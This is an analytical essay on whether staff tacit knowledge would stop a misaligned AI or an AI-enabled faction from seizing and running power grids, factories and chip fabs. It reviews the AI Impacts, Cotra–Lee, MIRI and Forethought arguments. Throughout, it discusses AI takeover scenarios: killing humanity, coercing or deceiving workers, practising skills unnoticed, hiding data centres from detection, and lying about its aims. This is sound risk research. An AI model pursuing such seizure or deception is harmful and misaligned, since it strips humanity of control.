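# Tacit knowledge as an obstacle to AI-enabled seizure of factories, power grids and chip fabs

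## What running a plant requires, and what its staff know that manuals leave out

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people can do or recognise but have not written down, and in some cases could not. It matters to AI safety because it may affect whether an AI system with aims its makers never intended, or a small group of people using AI, could take over a country's factories, power grid or chip plants and keep them running if the staff left, refused to work or died. If they could not, anyone who wanted the electricity and the chips would still need the labour of a great many people, who could withhold it.

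Taking control of a plant does not supply the people who know how to run it. A seizer, meaning whoever takes control of a plant against the will of its owners or staff, may do so by force, by law or by hacking, for example with soldiers, a decree that transfers ownership, or stolen passwords to the control system. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a case that isolates the role of staff knowledge. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the factories. He thinks it could take decades, even though nobody in his scenario resists, nothing breaks, and only the employees' knowledge is missing.

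### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), explains the reasoning with the example of a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to explain how and may ride perfectly well while holding a false theory of it. Polanyi distinguished two kinds of awareness. The cyclist has focal knowledge of the ride as a whole, which she attends to, and subsidiary knowledge of the many small muscular movements she relies on. She knows she has those movements right only because the ride goes well. She cannot rely on the movements and focus on them at the same time, so if she turns her full attention to them one by one, she can no longer ride properly. An expert asked to list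 everything she does will therefore give an incomplete list, however willing she is.

Polanyi considered two replies. The first is that an observer could film the performance and identify its parts. He agreed that such motion studies find some of the parts and help with training, but held that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every part must still discover the knack of combining them. The second is that people teach skills every day, so they must be able to state them. Polanyi answered that teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, through which the pupil discovers what the teacher could not put into words. Medical students, for example, learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but cannot use this knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. How much a learner must discover beyond the instructions therefore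 depends partly on the learner, though Polanyi had no reason to pursue this point. A manual that is useless to one reader may be enough for a cleverer one, or for one who has worked on similar machines.

*Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) collects Polanyi's passages on industry, including one in which he maintained that even steelmaking and the manufacture of cloth involve "unspecifiable know-how" on which the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product depend. In lectures of the early 1960s, Polanyi added that every machine has an operational principle, an account of how its parts work together to serve its purpose, which engineers can write down. But this principle covers only a working machine. Explaining a failure requires examining the physical state of the particular machine, such as a worn bearing or a cracked weld. Manuals are therefore most useful for understanding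 a plant's design, and anyone who seizes a plant will need help most when its condition has departed from that design.

Explicit knowledge here means what a plant's manuals, drawings, software, logs and data contain, and tacit knowledge means everything else the staff can do or recognise. This use of "tacit" is broader than Polanyi's, since he was interested in what people cannot put into words. It also includes what the staff could have explained but were never asked about, because someone who seizes a plant after the staff have gone loses that knowledge too.

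### What operators know

Automated plants still have operators in the control room. A complex chemical plant can have several thousand control loops that affect one another, according to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*. Each loop controls a quantity, such as temperature, by adjusting a valve or heater. Vendors sell software that calculates better settings, but plants seldom let it act unsupervised, and operators check the results before applying them. Robert Taylor, in a chapter on knowledge and ignorance in plant operation, sees an enormous difference between following procedures and understanding what is happening in the plant. He writes that most experienced operators track the plant by "mental simulation", comparing the response they expect with the one they get, often by instinct.

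Plant staff's understanding combines different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Chemical Processing's podcast *What Makes an Expert in the Chemical Industry?* gives an example. A control room console displays a valve as 30% or 50% open, and newer operators tend to read that as the valve's actual position. Experts could explain in one sentence, if they thought to, that it is the position the controller has demanded and that a faulty valve may be in a different position.

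Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. In a plant, it includes a worker's trained ability to hear that a pump is running badly before any alarm sounds. Plants rely on this kind of skill more than their paperwork suggests. In *Sounds of the Process Unit*, published in the trade magazine Process Industry Informer, a contributor describes asking study teams how often they calibrate their employees' ears, noses and eyes. The teams laugh, but the question is fair if they use those senses as instruments.

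Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals have it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but bakers and their customers share a sense of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still count as good. A plant crew uses the same sort of judgement to decide how much risk to accept. Chemical Processing's speakers describe an operator who has a problem when no maintenance staff or analyser technician is on site, and who chooses a different course from the one he would choose at four in the afternoon. He is partly reasoning from known facts and partly relying on the crew's shared, unwritten sense of what it can safely attempt without help.

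Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He means that qualification seriously, and he made it before large language models, which learn from an enormous record of human social life. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them. As long as relational knowledge stays unspoken, the only way to get it is to deal with a person who has it. This matters more to someone seizing a plant than whether the knowledge could have been written down, because if nobody recorded it, it is unavailable once the people who knew it have gone. A report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, describes retiring nuclear experts who answer questions with ease but take with them knowledge that nobody ever drew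 out of them.

The documents that remain may also no longer match the plant. The economist Michael Piore recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* that he began his doctoral research intending to collect the blueprints by which factories installed and ran new equipment, but found that installation did not follow blueprints. The design engineers or the vendor's staff got the machine running together with the plant's own craftsmen, and so became its first operators. They then gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling, who came to understand the machine differently from its designers, had great trouble explaining what they were doing, and often altered the equipment to make it easier to run. Piore ties this to the Horndal effect, named after a Swedish iron works where productivity rose by an average of two per cent a year for fifteen years, or about 35% in total,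 with no additional capital investment. If learning on the job was the cause, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued, then a stranger with Horndal's original drawings would still have had a working plant, but a noticeably less productive one than its staff were running. The case doesn't show how quickly he could have caught up.

### Dispersed knowledge

Knowledge is dispersed when no single person or place holds all of it. The night shift knows things the day shift does not. Engineers at head office or a sister plant may have dealt with a fault the local crew has never seen. Much of the rest lies outside the company, with the contractors who overhaul the equipment and the suppliers who make the parts.

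The nuclear industry has documented this best because its safety rules require operators to think about it. The IAEA's *Knowledge Management Perspectives on Outsourcing in Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) notes that many processes would be prohibitively expensive or unrealistic to bring in-house, and that even a plant that has absorbed a contractor still needs outside help to procure, test and mount components. The simplest and most common way a plant loses knowledge through outsourcing is when a contractor or supplier fails to pass on everything that should have come with the job. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) says the most evident risk is that each phase of a plant's life employs a different workforce, so the designers' knowledge can be lost before the operators need it. Some utilities now track the risk of knowledge loss. The *Nuclear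 Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, includes a matrix for rating that risk and a section on the risk at external suppliers.

Because knowledge of how to run a plant is dispersed, someone who seizes a site with its whole workforce may still lack essential knowledge held by a supplier on another continent. But if the workforce leaves, the seizer may still be able to replace what it knew, provided that retired operators, sister plants and vendors have enough of the same knowledge and are willing to share it.

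### Three standards of operation

People who argue about whether a seizer could "run" a plant often mean different things by the word. The least demanding meaning is keeping the plant going for days or weeks, when stocks are full, the equipment is in the condition the old staff left it in, and the work is mostly routine.

Maintaining a plant for years is harder. Parts wear out, major overhauls come due, and faults appear that no current procedure covers. These jobs are infrequent, so fewer people have done them, and many of those people work for contractors.

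The most demanding standard is to replace and expand the plant, which means building new machines when the old ones are past repair, and then building more of them. This requires the makers of the machines, the makers of their components, and the mines. Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI belongs at this level. She means AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that could maintain themselves and increase their own numbers with no human labour, physical or mental. Her definition adds the condition that no humans do the work, whereas a human faction might replace and expand its plant by employing people. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy.

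### Running time against relearning time

Running time is how long a plant keeps working after its skilled staff are gone, relying on its existing condition, stocks and spare parts. Relearning time is how long the seizer needs to regain the missing knowledge by hiring, training, study or trial and error. Both differ from task to task. Whichever standard applies, a seizure lasts only if relearning time is shorter than running time for every essential task. A task is essential if the plant stops without it and the seizer cannot survive the stoppage; a faction can wait a year for new cars but not for clean water. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the seizure lasts, since an army could still retake a plant that runs perfectly.

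This example of the comparison, including its figures, is invented. A faction seizes a city and the chlorine works that treats its water, and all the skilled staff flee. The works has three essential tasks.

| Task (invented) | Running time | Relearning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the control room | 3 days on automatic control | 2 days, by hiring retired operators | Passes |
| Repairing pumps | 10 weeks on spare pumps | 6 weeks, by practising on scrapped ones | Passes |
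| Recoating the electrodes, formerly a contractor's job | 10 months until they wear out | 16 months, by trial and error | Fails |

The plant runs for ten months and then stops because no one has learned to recoat an electrode, which would take another six months. Success at the other two tasks does not make up for this. Judged over days or weeks, the seizure still succeeded, and an observer in the ninth month might well have concluded that the staff had never been needed.

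The faction can make the electrodes last longer, learn faster, or do both. For example, halving output might stretch the electrodes' life to 14 months, and finding one of the contractor's former technicians might cut the learning to 12 months. In this example, neither change is enough alone, but together they leave two months to spare.

Real cases are more complicated, mostly in ways that hurt the seizer. Relearning begins only when the seizer notices that something is missing, and relational knowledge is the kind nobody thinks to mention. A faction that discovered the electrode problem in the fifth month would have lost the time it needed. Trial and error can also break equipment, which shortens how long the plant can run, and a small group may have to learn the tasks one at a time.

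### Who might seize a plant

Most seizers in the historical record were armies and governments, and they had no AI. Four kinds of seizer matter for the future, and they start with different resources.

An AI acting alone has no human workers, only the robots and remotely controlled equipment it can reach and the documents and data feeds it can copy. An AI with captive workers also has human labour, though not necessarily skilled labour. Cotra describes something close to this when she imagines an AI directing unskilled labourers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee agrees that this could work in theory if the people were willing, but captives by definition are not.

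The other two kinds are human factions that use AI to do work that once required many people's cooperation. When a faction seizes power this way, it is called an AI-enabled coup. A faction that holds a state has police, courts and a treasury, so it can order or pay the old staff to stay. Where they do stay, no one has to relearn how to run the plant. The faction can also keep buying parts and services from foreign firms willing to deal with it. A faction that does not hold a state may have little besides the plant, while the government it is defying still controls the roads, banks and suppliers.

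## The case that a seizer cannot do without the staff

An AI that killed everyone would lose every skilled worker at once, which makes it the extreme case of a seizer without staff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would end humanity, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, replies that the AI would probably lose as well. ("TAI" is short for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly.)

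### The AI Impacts argument

Set out as numbered premises, the argument is this:

1. AI systems run in data centres, which take electricity from a grid that people operate. Countless parts of the grid can break, and people make the replacements.
2. GPUs, the chips that do most of an AI system's computing, last about five to seven years.
3. Making new GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Only a few firms can carry out each step, and they are scattered around the world.
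4. Much of what those firms know is local and sits in engineers' minds. New engineers acquire it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have had trouble copying it.
5. Killing everyone would therefore destroy the system that keeps the AI running.
6. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.

An AI with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone until it can replace them. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might have no such goals, but then there is also less reason to expect it to seek power and kill people. An AI could still destroy humanity and itself together, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims.

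The AI would have years to learn chipmaking before its GPUs wore out, but only if it could keep the grid from failing in the first weeks. The grid argument depends less on tacit knowledge, because even if grid workers had written down everything they knew, an AI with no robots could not replace a broken transformer. Only the premise about engineers' minds is directly about tacit knowledge, and it matters most for chipmaking.

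Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, came to a related conclusion by asking how an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need, including the ability to keep operating without human support. Some communities would isolate themselves during a pandemic, for example, and the AI would have to last long enough to reach them. This requirement applies even to an AI with no goal beyond human extinction, because it would have to outlast most of its victims to kill the rest.

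### Learning the work beforehand

AI Impacts accepts that a capable enough AI might work out how to do everything itself, but says the AI would have to test its skills first or gamble its future on abilities it had never used. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find some skills hard to learn.

The number of steps in chipmaking makes the gamble worse. To take invented figures, if there were a hundred essential steps and the AI had an independent 99% chance of being able to do each one, it would have only about a 37% chance of being able to do them all. It could still correct its mistakes, so the main danger is a mistake it can't correct before its existing chips wear out.

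The AI could practise in advance, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice. It should be much easier to find out whether a superintelligent AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its aims, which looks very hard.

Research on whether governments could find secret data centres gives some indirect support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that satellites can see large data centres and the power lines that feed them, and that burying the lines would require long construction work that satellites could also see. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses chip sales instead. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and many of the rest probably can be too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. It concludes that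 hiding a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) would be difficult, though nobody can rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less confident. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and a state that spread its computing across many sites could probably assemble hundreds of megawatts in secret.

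A plant for advanced chips should be harder to hide than a data centre, because it would need lithography machines that only ASML makes. But an AI could practise repairing pumps in an ordinary workshop. The argument from detection is therefore strongest for chipmaking and much weaker for the many smaller skills that a power station needs.

The argument also assumes that people who saw an AI practising would want to stop it. AI Impacts mentions one request that should alarm them, asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing self-replicating spacecraft. But a contract to automate maintenance at one power station would alarm nobody, and neither would the next one. If owners hand over the work because it saves money, the AI practises in full view and with their encouragement. Seeing the practice then helps only if someone tracks which jobs still need people.

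### Getting the staff to help

An AI that couldn't do the work might persuade or enslave the people who could, until it had learned from them. AI Impacts answers that it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread across many countries, and that this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. "All" is too strong, because one willing engineer is enough where several share a skill, but the AI would still need somebody for every essential skill.

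A reply that appears to be Lee's, in the comments on an earlier Understanding AI article, explains why dispersed, partly tacit knowledge would be slow to collect. If a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably work out what was happening and tell them to stop answering. Another commenter objected that large organisations are not very good at resisting phishing, in which a fraudster impersonates someone trustworthy. That is true, but phishing succeeds when one employee makes one mistake, whereas learning how to run a chip plant would mean fooling many employees for a long time.

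*The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay, claims that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and that it could not extract tacit knowledge from people who refused to cooperate. One of its examples is a machine that runs slightly hotter than its specification, so the morning shift adjusts a setting to compensate. Another is an expert who feels that something is wrong with a production run. The hot machine is a case of relational knowledge, which a frightened employee could give away in a sentence. The expert's feeling is much harder to hand over, but a captor who can make her stay at her post and use her judgement may not need an explanation. The obstacle is then her willingness to do the job well.

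### Lee's argument from missing experts

Timothy B. Lee defended a similar position in a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. He imagined that the semiconductor workforce had vanished, including thousands of people in Taiwan who each handle something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid one problem. The rest of humanity would still have billions of pairs of hands, so if restarting the fabs took decades, a shortage of robots could not be the reason.

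Lee calls this "quite possible" without estimating how likely it is, and says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view of what limits it. He also says some AI might already have the information by then, because companies would have automated the routine work. Cotra bases her reply on that possibility and on AI's growing ability to learn by trial and error.

Lee's Understanding AI article *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025) suggests why even a very intelligent newcomer would take a long time to learn. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can design an AI to have particular aims, because engineers grow AI systems through training without understanding what develops inside them. Lee agrees, but uses the point to dispute their belief that a superintelligence might "crack the secrets of DNA"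 within a week. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, he argues, a superintelligence will have to experiment on them, and real experiments are slow and often go wrong. Chess is a poor guide to such systems because its rules are simple and both players can see the whole board.

Lee's argument implies that relearning how to run a seized plant takes some minimum time. If each trial takes a month and the seizer needs ten trials in sequence, it needs ten months, however fast it thinks. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of trials, and more equipment can let some run at the same time, so the argument doesn't establish how long that minimum is.

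Commenters on the earlier article disputed whether the need for physical testing could fall to zero. The same commenter, apparently Lee, said that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it, since a supplier might have given the wrong specification for a part. A reader replied that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, without building trial versions, because they rely on models drawn from past experience. Both examples are sound, and both apply to a seized plant. The physics and manuals needed to understand its general design are available, as with the skyscraper, but a model built from the drawings would miss wear and alterations to its machines, just as it would miss the rocket's faulty part.

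### Lee's argument from missing hands

Lee's other argument in the debate is about physical work and would hold even if an AI knew everything. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple, cheap machine with a human helper usually beats a humanoid robot. People would carry parts to the machines, repair them when they break, climb telephone poles to replace cables, and move through crawl spaces to connect cables. This work is spread across the world, so no single town could supply the labour. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the last 1%. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might eventually be enough to support an AI population, but Lee thought tens of millions more likely.

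An AI that lacked only hands could direct willing but unskilled people through earpieces, which Lee expects to become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether. The lack of hands therefore shows that a seizer needs workers, but not that it needs the existing skilled staff. For that, Lee has to rely on the expertise lost with the vanished workforce.

Lee puts the chance of full self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee bases his estimates mainly on the slow progress of robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. One company he visited has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits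 held them back. Once someone builds a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired humanoids.

The forecaster would change his mind if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Since the forecast depends so heavily on robots, it is a poor measure of how long tacit knowledge would delay a seizer who already has human workers.

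### The AI's partial solutions

One commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that its author never tries to think from the AI's side, and so overstates the difficulties by missing "obvious partial mitigations". Other readers suggest mitigations such as keeping a fraction of humanity at work, possibly for generations, and finding a much simpler way to make the AI's hardware. The AI could also wait until it controlled so much automated industry that it had years to learn how to repair and expand it.

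This is a serious objection because partial solutions add up, as they did in the invented example of the chlorine works. An AI that couldn't make new GPUs might run its old ones gently, take more from abandoned data centres and meanwhile learn to make a cruder chip. AI Impacts rejects each option separately and doesn't consider what they could achieve together.

However, an AI that keeps people at work still needs them, as the view claims. Cotra accepts part of this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, writing that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either. She adds that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a dependent AI might gain power, for example by paying people and companies,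 influencing leaders or hacking critical infrastructure. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, notes that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people.

The AI Impacts argument supports the claim that people will survive more strongly than the claim that they will stay in charge. Being irreplaceable gives workers power only if enough of them can refuse to work, and keep refusing under threat. The argument also doesn't rule out harm from a careless AI. One reader imagined a system that hacks its way to control of computers and power supplies, does terrible damage, and discovers when it needs a repair that nobody is left to make it.

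### What the view depends on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that people on opposite sides of the existential risk debate mostly disagree about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. The dispute over staff fits that pattern, because Lee agrees with Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

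Against an AI with no human workers, the view needs only one essential job that robots can't do before the plant stops. Against a seizer who has workers but has lost the skilled staff, it needs at least one essential task for which all of the following are true:

- The documents and data that the seizer can copy leave out something the task requires.
- No AI system has already learned it through ordinary commercial use.
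- The people who know it, inside the plant or elsewhere, will neither share it nor do the work themselves, for money or under threat.
- Finding it out afresh takes longer than the equipment, chips and spare parts last.

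## The case that AI could do without them

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, does not dispute that chip workers know things their textbooks leave out, but she expects AI systems to have that knowledge, or to be able to get it quickly, by the time they need it. Others who think AI could manage without the staff make different claims, each of which would have to be refuted separately: that a small workforce would be enough, that owners will hand over their plants voluntarily, or that an AI could build a new kind of industry and abandon the old one.

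### Learning the work

In the debate with Lee, Cotra gave two answers to Lee's story of the vanished chip workers. One was that companies would already have trained AI on what the workers knew, because automating their jobs is profitable. She had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Nobody has to put the skill into words. Suppose a machine in a fab needs an odd setting to avoid an odd problem. A system that had tried thousands of settings, and measured how many good chips came from each, could find the right one without learning why it works. The engineer may not have known why either. But the system would need the plant's measurements, and either real machines or a very good simulation on which to make its mistakes.

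Her other answer was that AI may become good at learning in general. Given a job it had never done, such a system would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Training in advance suits frequent jobs, which provide plenty of practice. A repair needed once a decade provides very little, and a fault that nobody has seen before provides none, so the AI would have to learn to handle these as it worked. That would shorten relearning time, whereas training in advance could eliminate it.

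Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chipmakers have a strong reason to automate, because American fab projects keep running short of trained people. Cotra agreed, adding that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee was less sure. He guessed that fabs automated most of their routine work long ago, and that people remain because fixing the machines sometimes takes very specific knowledge. If he is right, that knowledge is the most valuable thing an AI could learn in a fab and the hardest for it to practise.

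Collier then raised a harder problem. Chipmaking depends on thousands of components and materials from further up the supply chain, and their makers have much less to gain from training an AI. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with a special method for each, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from training on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to go the same way, in which case nobody would have to build an AI specially for the firm that makes one kind of valve. One weakness in the analogy is that people had already written down an enormous amount of code, conversation and prose, but not their tacit knowledge.

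Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled physical work if somebody competent controls it. Binder concedes that current AI systems are not close to this ability, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

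He then calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each one holds. He finds that output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods. This is a useful estimate of how quickly machines could make more machines, but it is not evidence that AI could learn to run them, because Binder assumes the AI already has the judgement of an experienced foreman. The tables can't test that assumption. They record the steel and electricity a valve maker buys from other industries, but have no entry for its foreman's judgement.

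### Cotra's forecast and her milestones

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In her example, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. They would have to maintain and copy themselves, and find substitutes whenever a material ran short.

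Ability alone would not be enough. The Planned Obsolescence post explains that if people were still building and maintaining the power stations when the plague came, an AI that knew how to do the work might struggle to get robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that such a gap between ability and deployment would last. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, with regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks delaying them by no more than a couple of years. That is easier to believe of AI companies than of electricity utilities, which answer to regulators and are less willing to experiment. She answers that AI companies could take over slow-moving parts of the supply chain themselves.

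Self-sufficiency is hard to observe before a catastrophe, so Cotra has also proposed milestones for particular sectors of the economy. Another Planned Obsolescence post defines them by how much output would fall if every person in the sector stopped work. Today it would fall by 100% in every major sector. Farms are highly mechanized, but their tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle without people.

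A sector reaches what she calls adequacy once losing all its people would cut output by less than 100%, so that machines can keep producing something by themselves, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing all the people. People may still be better at many important tasks, but their labour as a whole matters less. Supremacy comes when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down or spoil its moves. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find people equally unhelpful in building a power plant.

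Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants. She thinks research is close to adequacy and would not be totally shocked if it were already there. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

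Cotra expects automated research to produce an AI that learns very fast and can then pick up the knowledge held by firms such as valve makers. Companies would not need to capture that knowledge one firm at a time. Her forecast for factories therefore depends on her forecast for research, and on the assumption that an AI that learns fast in software will also learn fast on a factory floor, where a trial can take weeks.

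Adequacy is the threshold that matters most to someone who seizes a plant, because they may be content to run it badly. Cotra notes that it will be hard to tell when AI first reaches this threshold, because no company would hand work over to systems that could only just do it. It is therefore risky to assume that a plant needs its human staff just because it still has them. The AI would not know whether it could run the plant without them either.

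An automated chip industry could be adequate by Cotra's definition and still make too few chips to sustain an AI population. If GPUs last five to seven years, as AI Impacts supposes, the population would have to replace roughly 14% to 20% of them every year to stay the same size. An industry that replaced only 5% a year would still count as adequate.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra is also interested in weaker conditions than full self-sufficiency, such as an AI population that depends on only a thousand or so unskilled people with earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Cotra imagines these people working alongside millions of robots and doing only the leftover jobs, like the person in an almost fully automated factory who moves things from one place to another.

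She cares about the number of people AI needs because it changes what a takeover requires. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions, and an AI that depended on that many people would have to keep whole countries fed, paid and reasonably obedient. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

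Lee expects the scattered leftover jobs to need far more people than that, though he is unsure whether the total is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argues against the low figure that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use bad humanoid robots instead and repair or replace them whenever they broke down. An economy that needed so few people would therefore be very close to needing none. The argument works if the robots' only fault is that they keep breaking. If they also lack some ability, such as a sensitive grip, replacing them every week would not help, and a few thousand people with good hands could remain essential for years.

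Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a version with many more people and no coercion. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined superintelligent systems at first paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. The systems could hire people who knew nothing about construction and coach them through every step, watching through the workers' phones. Meanwhile the AI's owners would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots. Kokotajlo's workers would follow the AI's instructions because they were paid to, whereas Lee had hoped that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an earpiece.

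Binder thinks a shortage of people would limit production even less. If machines could do everything except one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could all move to the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that workers are interchangeable. A lorry driver who loses his job to automation cannot recoat an electrode unless somebody teaches him, so a million spare drivers would not relieve the shortage if only forty people knew how to do it.

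An earpiece would solve that problem only if the AI at the other end knew how to recoat electrodes. The case for a small workforce therefore depends on whether AI can learn the work and on how much of the work a camera and microphone can convey. They pick up a gauge reading or a rattling pump, but not the heat of a casing, the smell of burning insulation or the way a bolt feels just before it shears. A novice could report these things but, unlike an experienced mechanic, might have to be asked. Extra sensors would detect some of what the camera and microphone miss.

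### Owners who hand over control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, now tries to persuade governments and companies to stop before they build superintelligence. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will give AI control of critical infrastructure willingly, even enthusiastically, and will miss whatever chance they have to take it back. The essay rejects the picture of an AI taking plants from people who want to keep them.

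The argument begins with the money AI can save or earn. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40%. Savings like that soon become expected, and owners then stop checking the AI's decisions. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm's staff study every recommendation until they understand it. The other firm acts on recommendations without studying them, so it makes many more trades a day and earns far more. Since owners also keep switching to the best system they can afford, the first AI powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably already be running much of the economy.

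By then nobody will want to give up AI. If a hospital used to save a hundred patients a week and now saves two hundred with AI, switching the AI off means letting another hundred people die each week. Even a brief shutdown can be hard to agree on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

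In a voluntary handover, the AI learns while experienced staff are still there to correct it, whereas after a seizure the learning starts only once they have left. The staff in a handover leave only when their employer no longer wants to pay them. By the time the AI has aims of its own to pursue, it may have nothing left to learn. Humans could even become the ones who lack the tacit knowledge. Thirty years after the last operators retired, a government that wanted to run its power stations without AI would have the drawings and the machines, but nobody with experience of running them.

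However, the essay's examples are mostly of work done on a screen. An AI can control the speed of cooling fans, but a mechanic still has to replace their bearings. Owners might hand over every decision in a plant and still employ mechanics, which would leave the AI in control but dependent on people. In trading, speed is profitable and most mistakes cost only money. A mistake in a chemical plant can kill the crew, and plant operators seldom let software change even the control settings unsupervised, so plant owners will probably hand over decisions more slowly than traders. They would still have a financial incentive to automate. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

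### Rulers who can do without cooperation

Apart from cost, a human ruler might want an AI workforce in order to depend less on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems could do all this work and were loyal to one person, that limit would disappear. Strikes and civil disobedience might no longer have any effect, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

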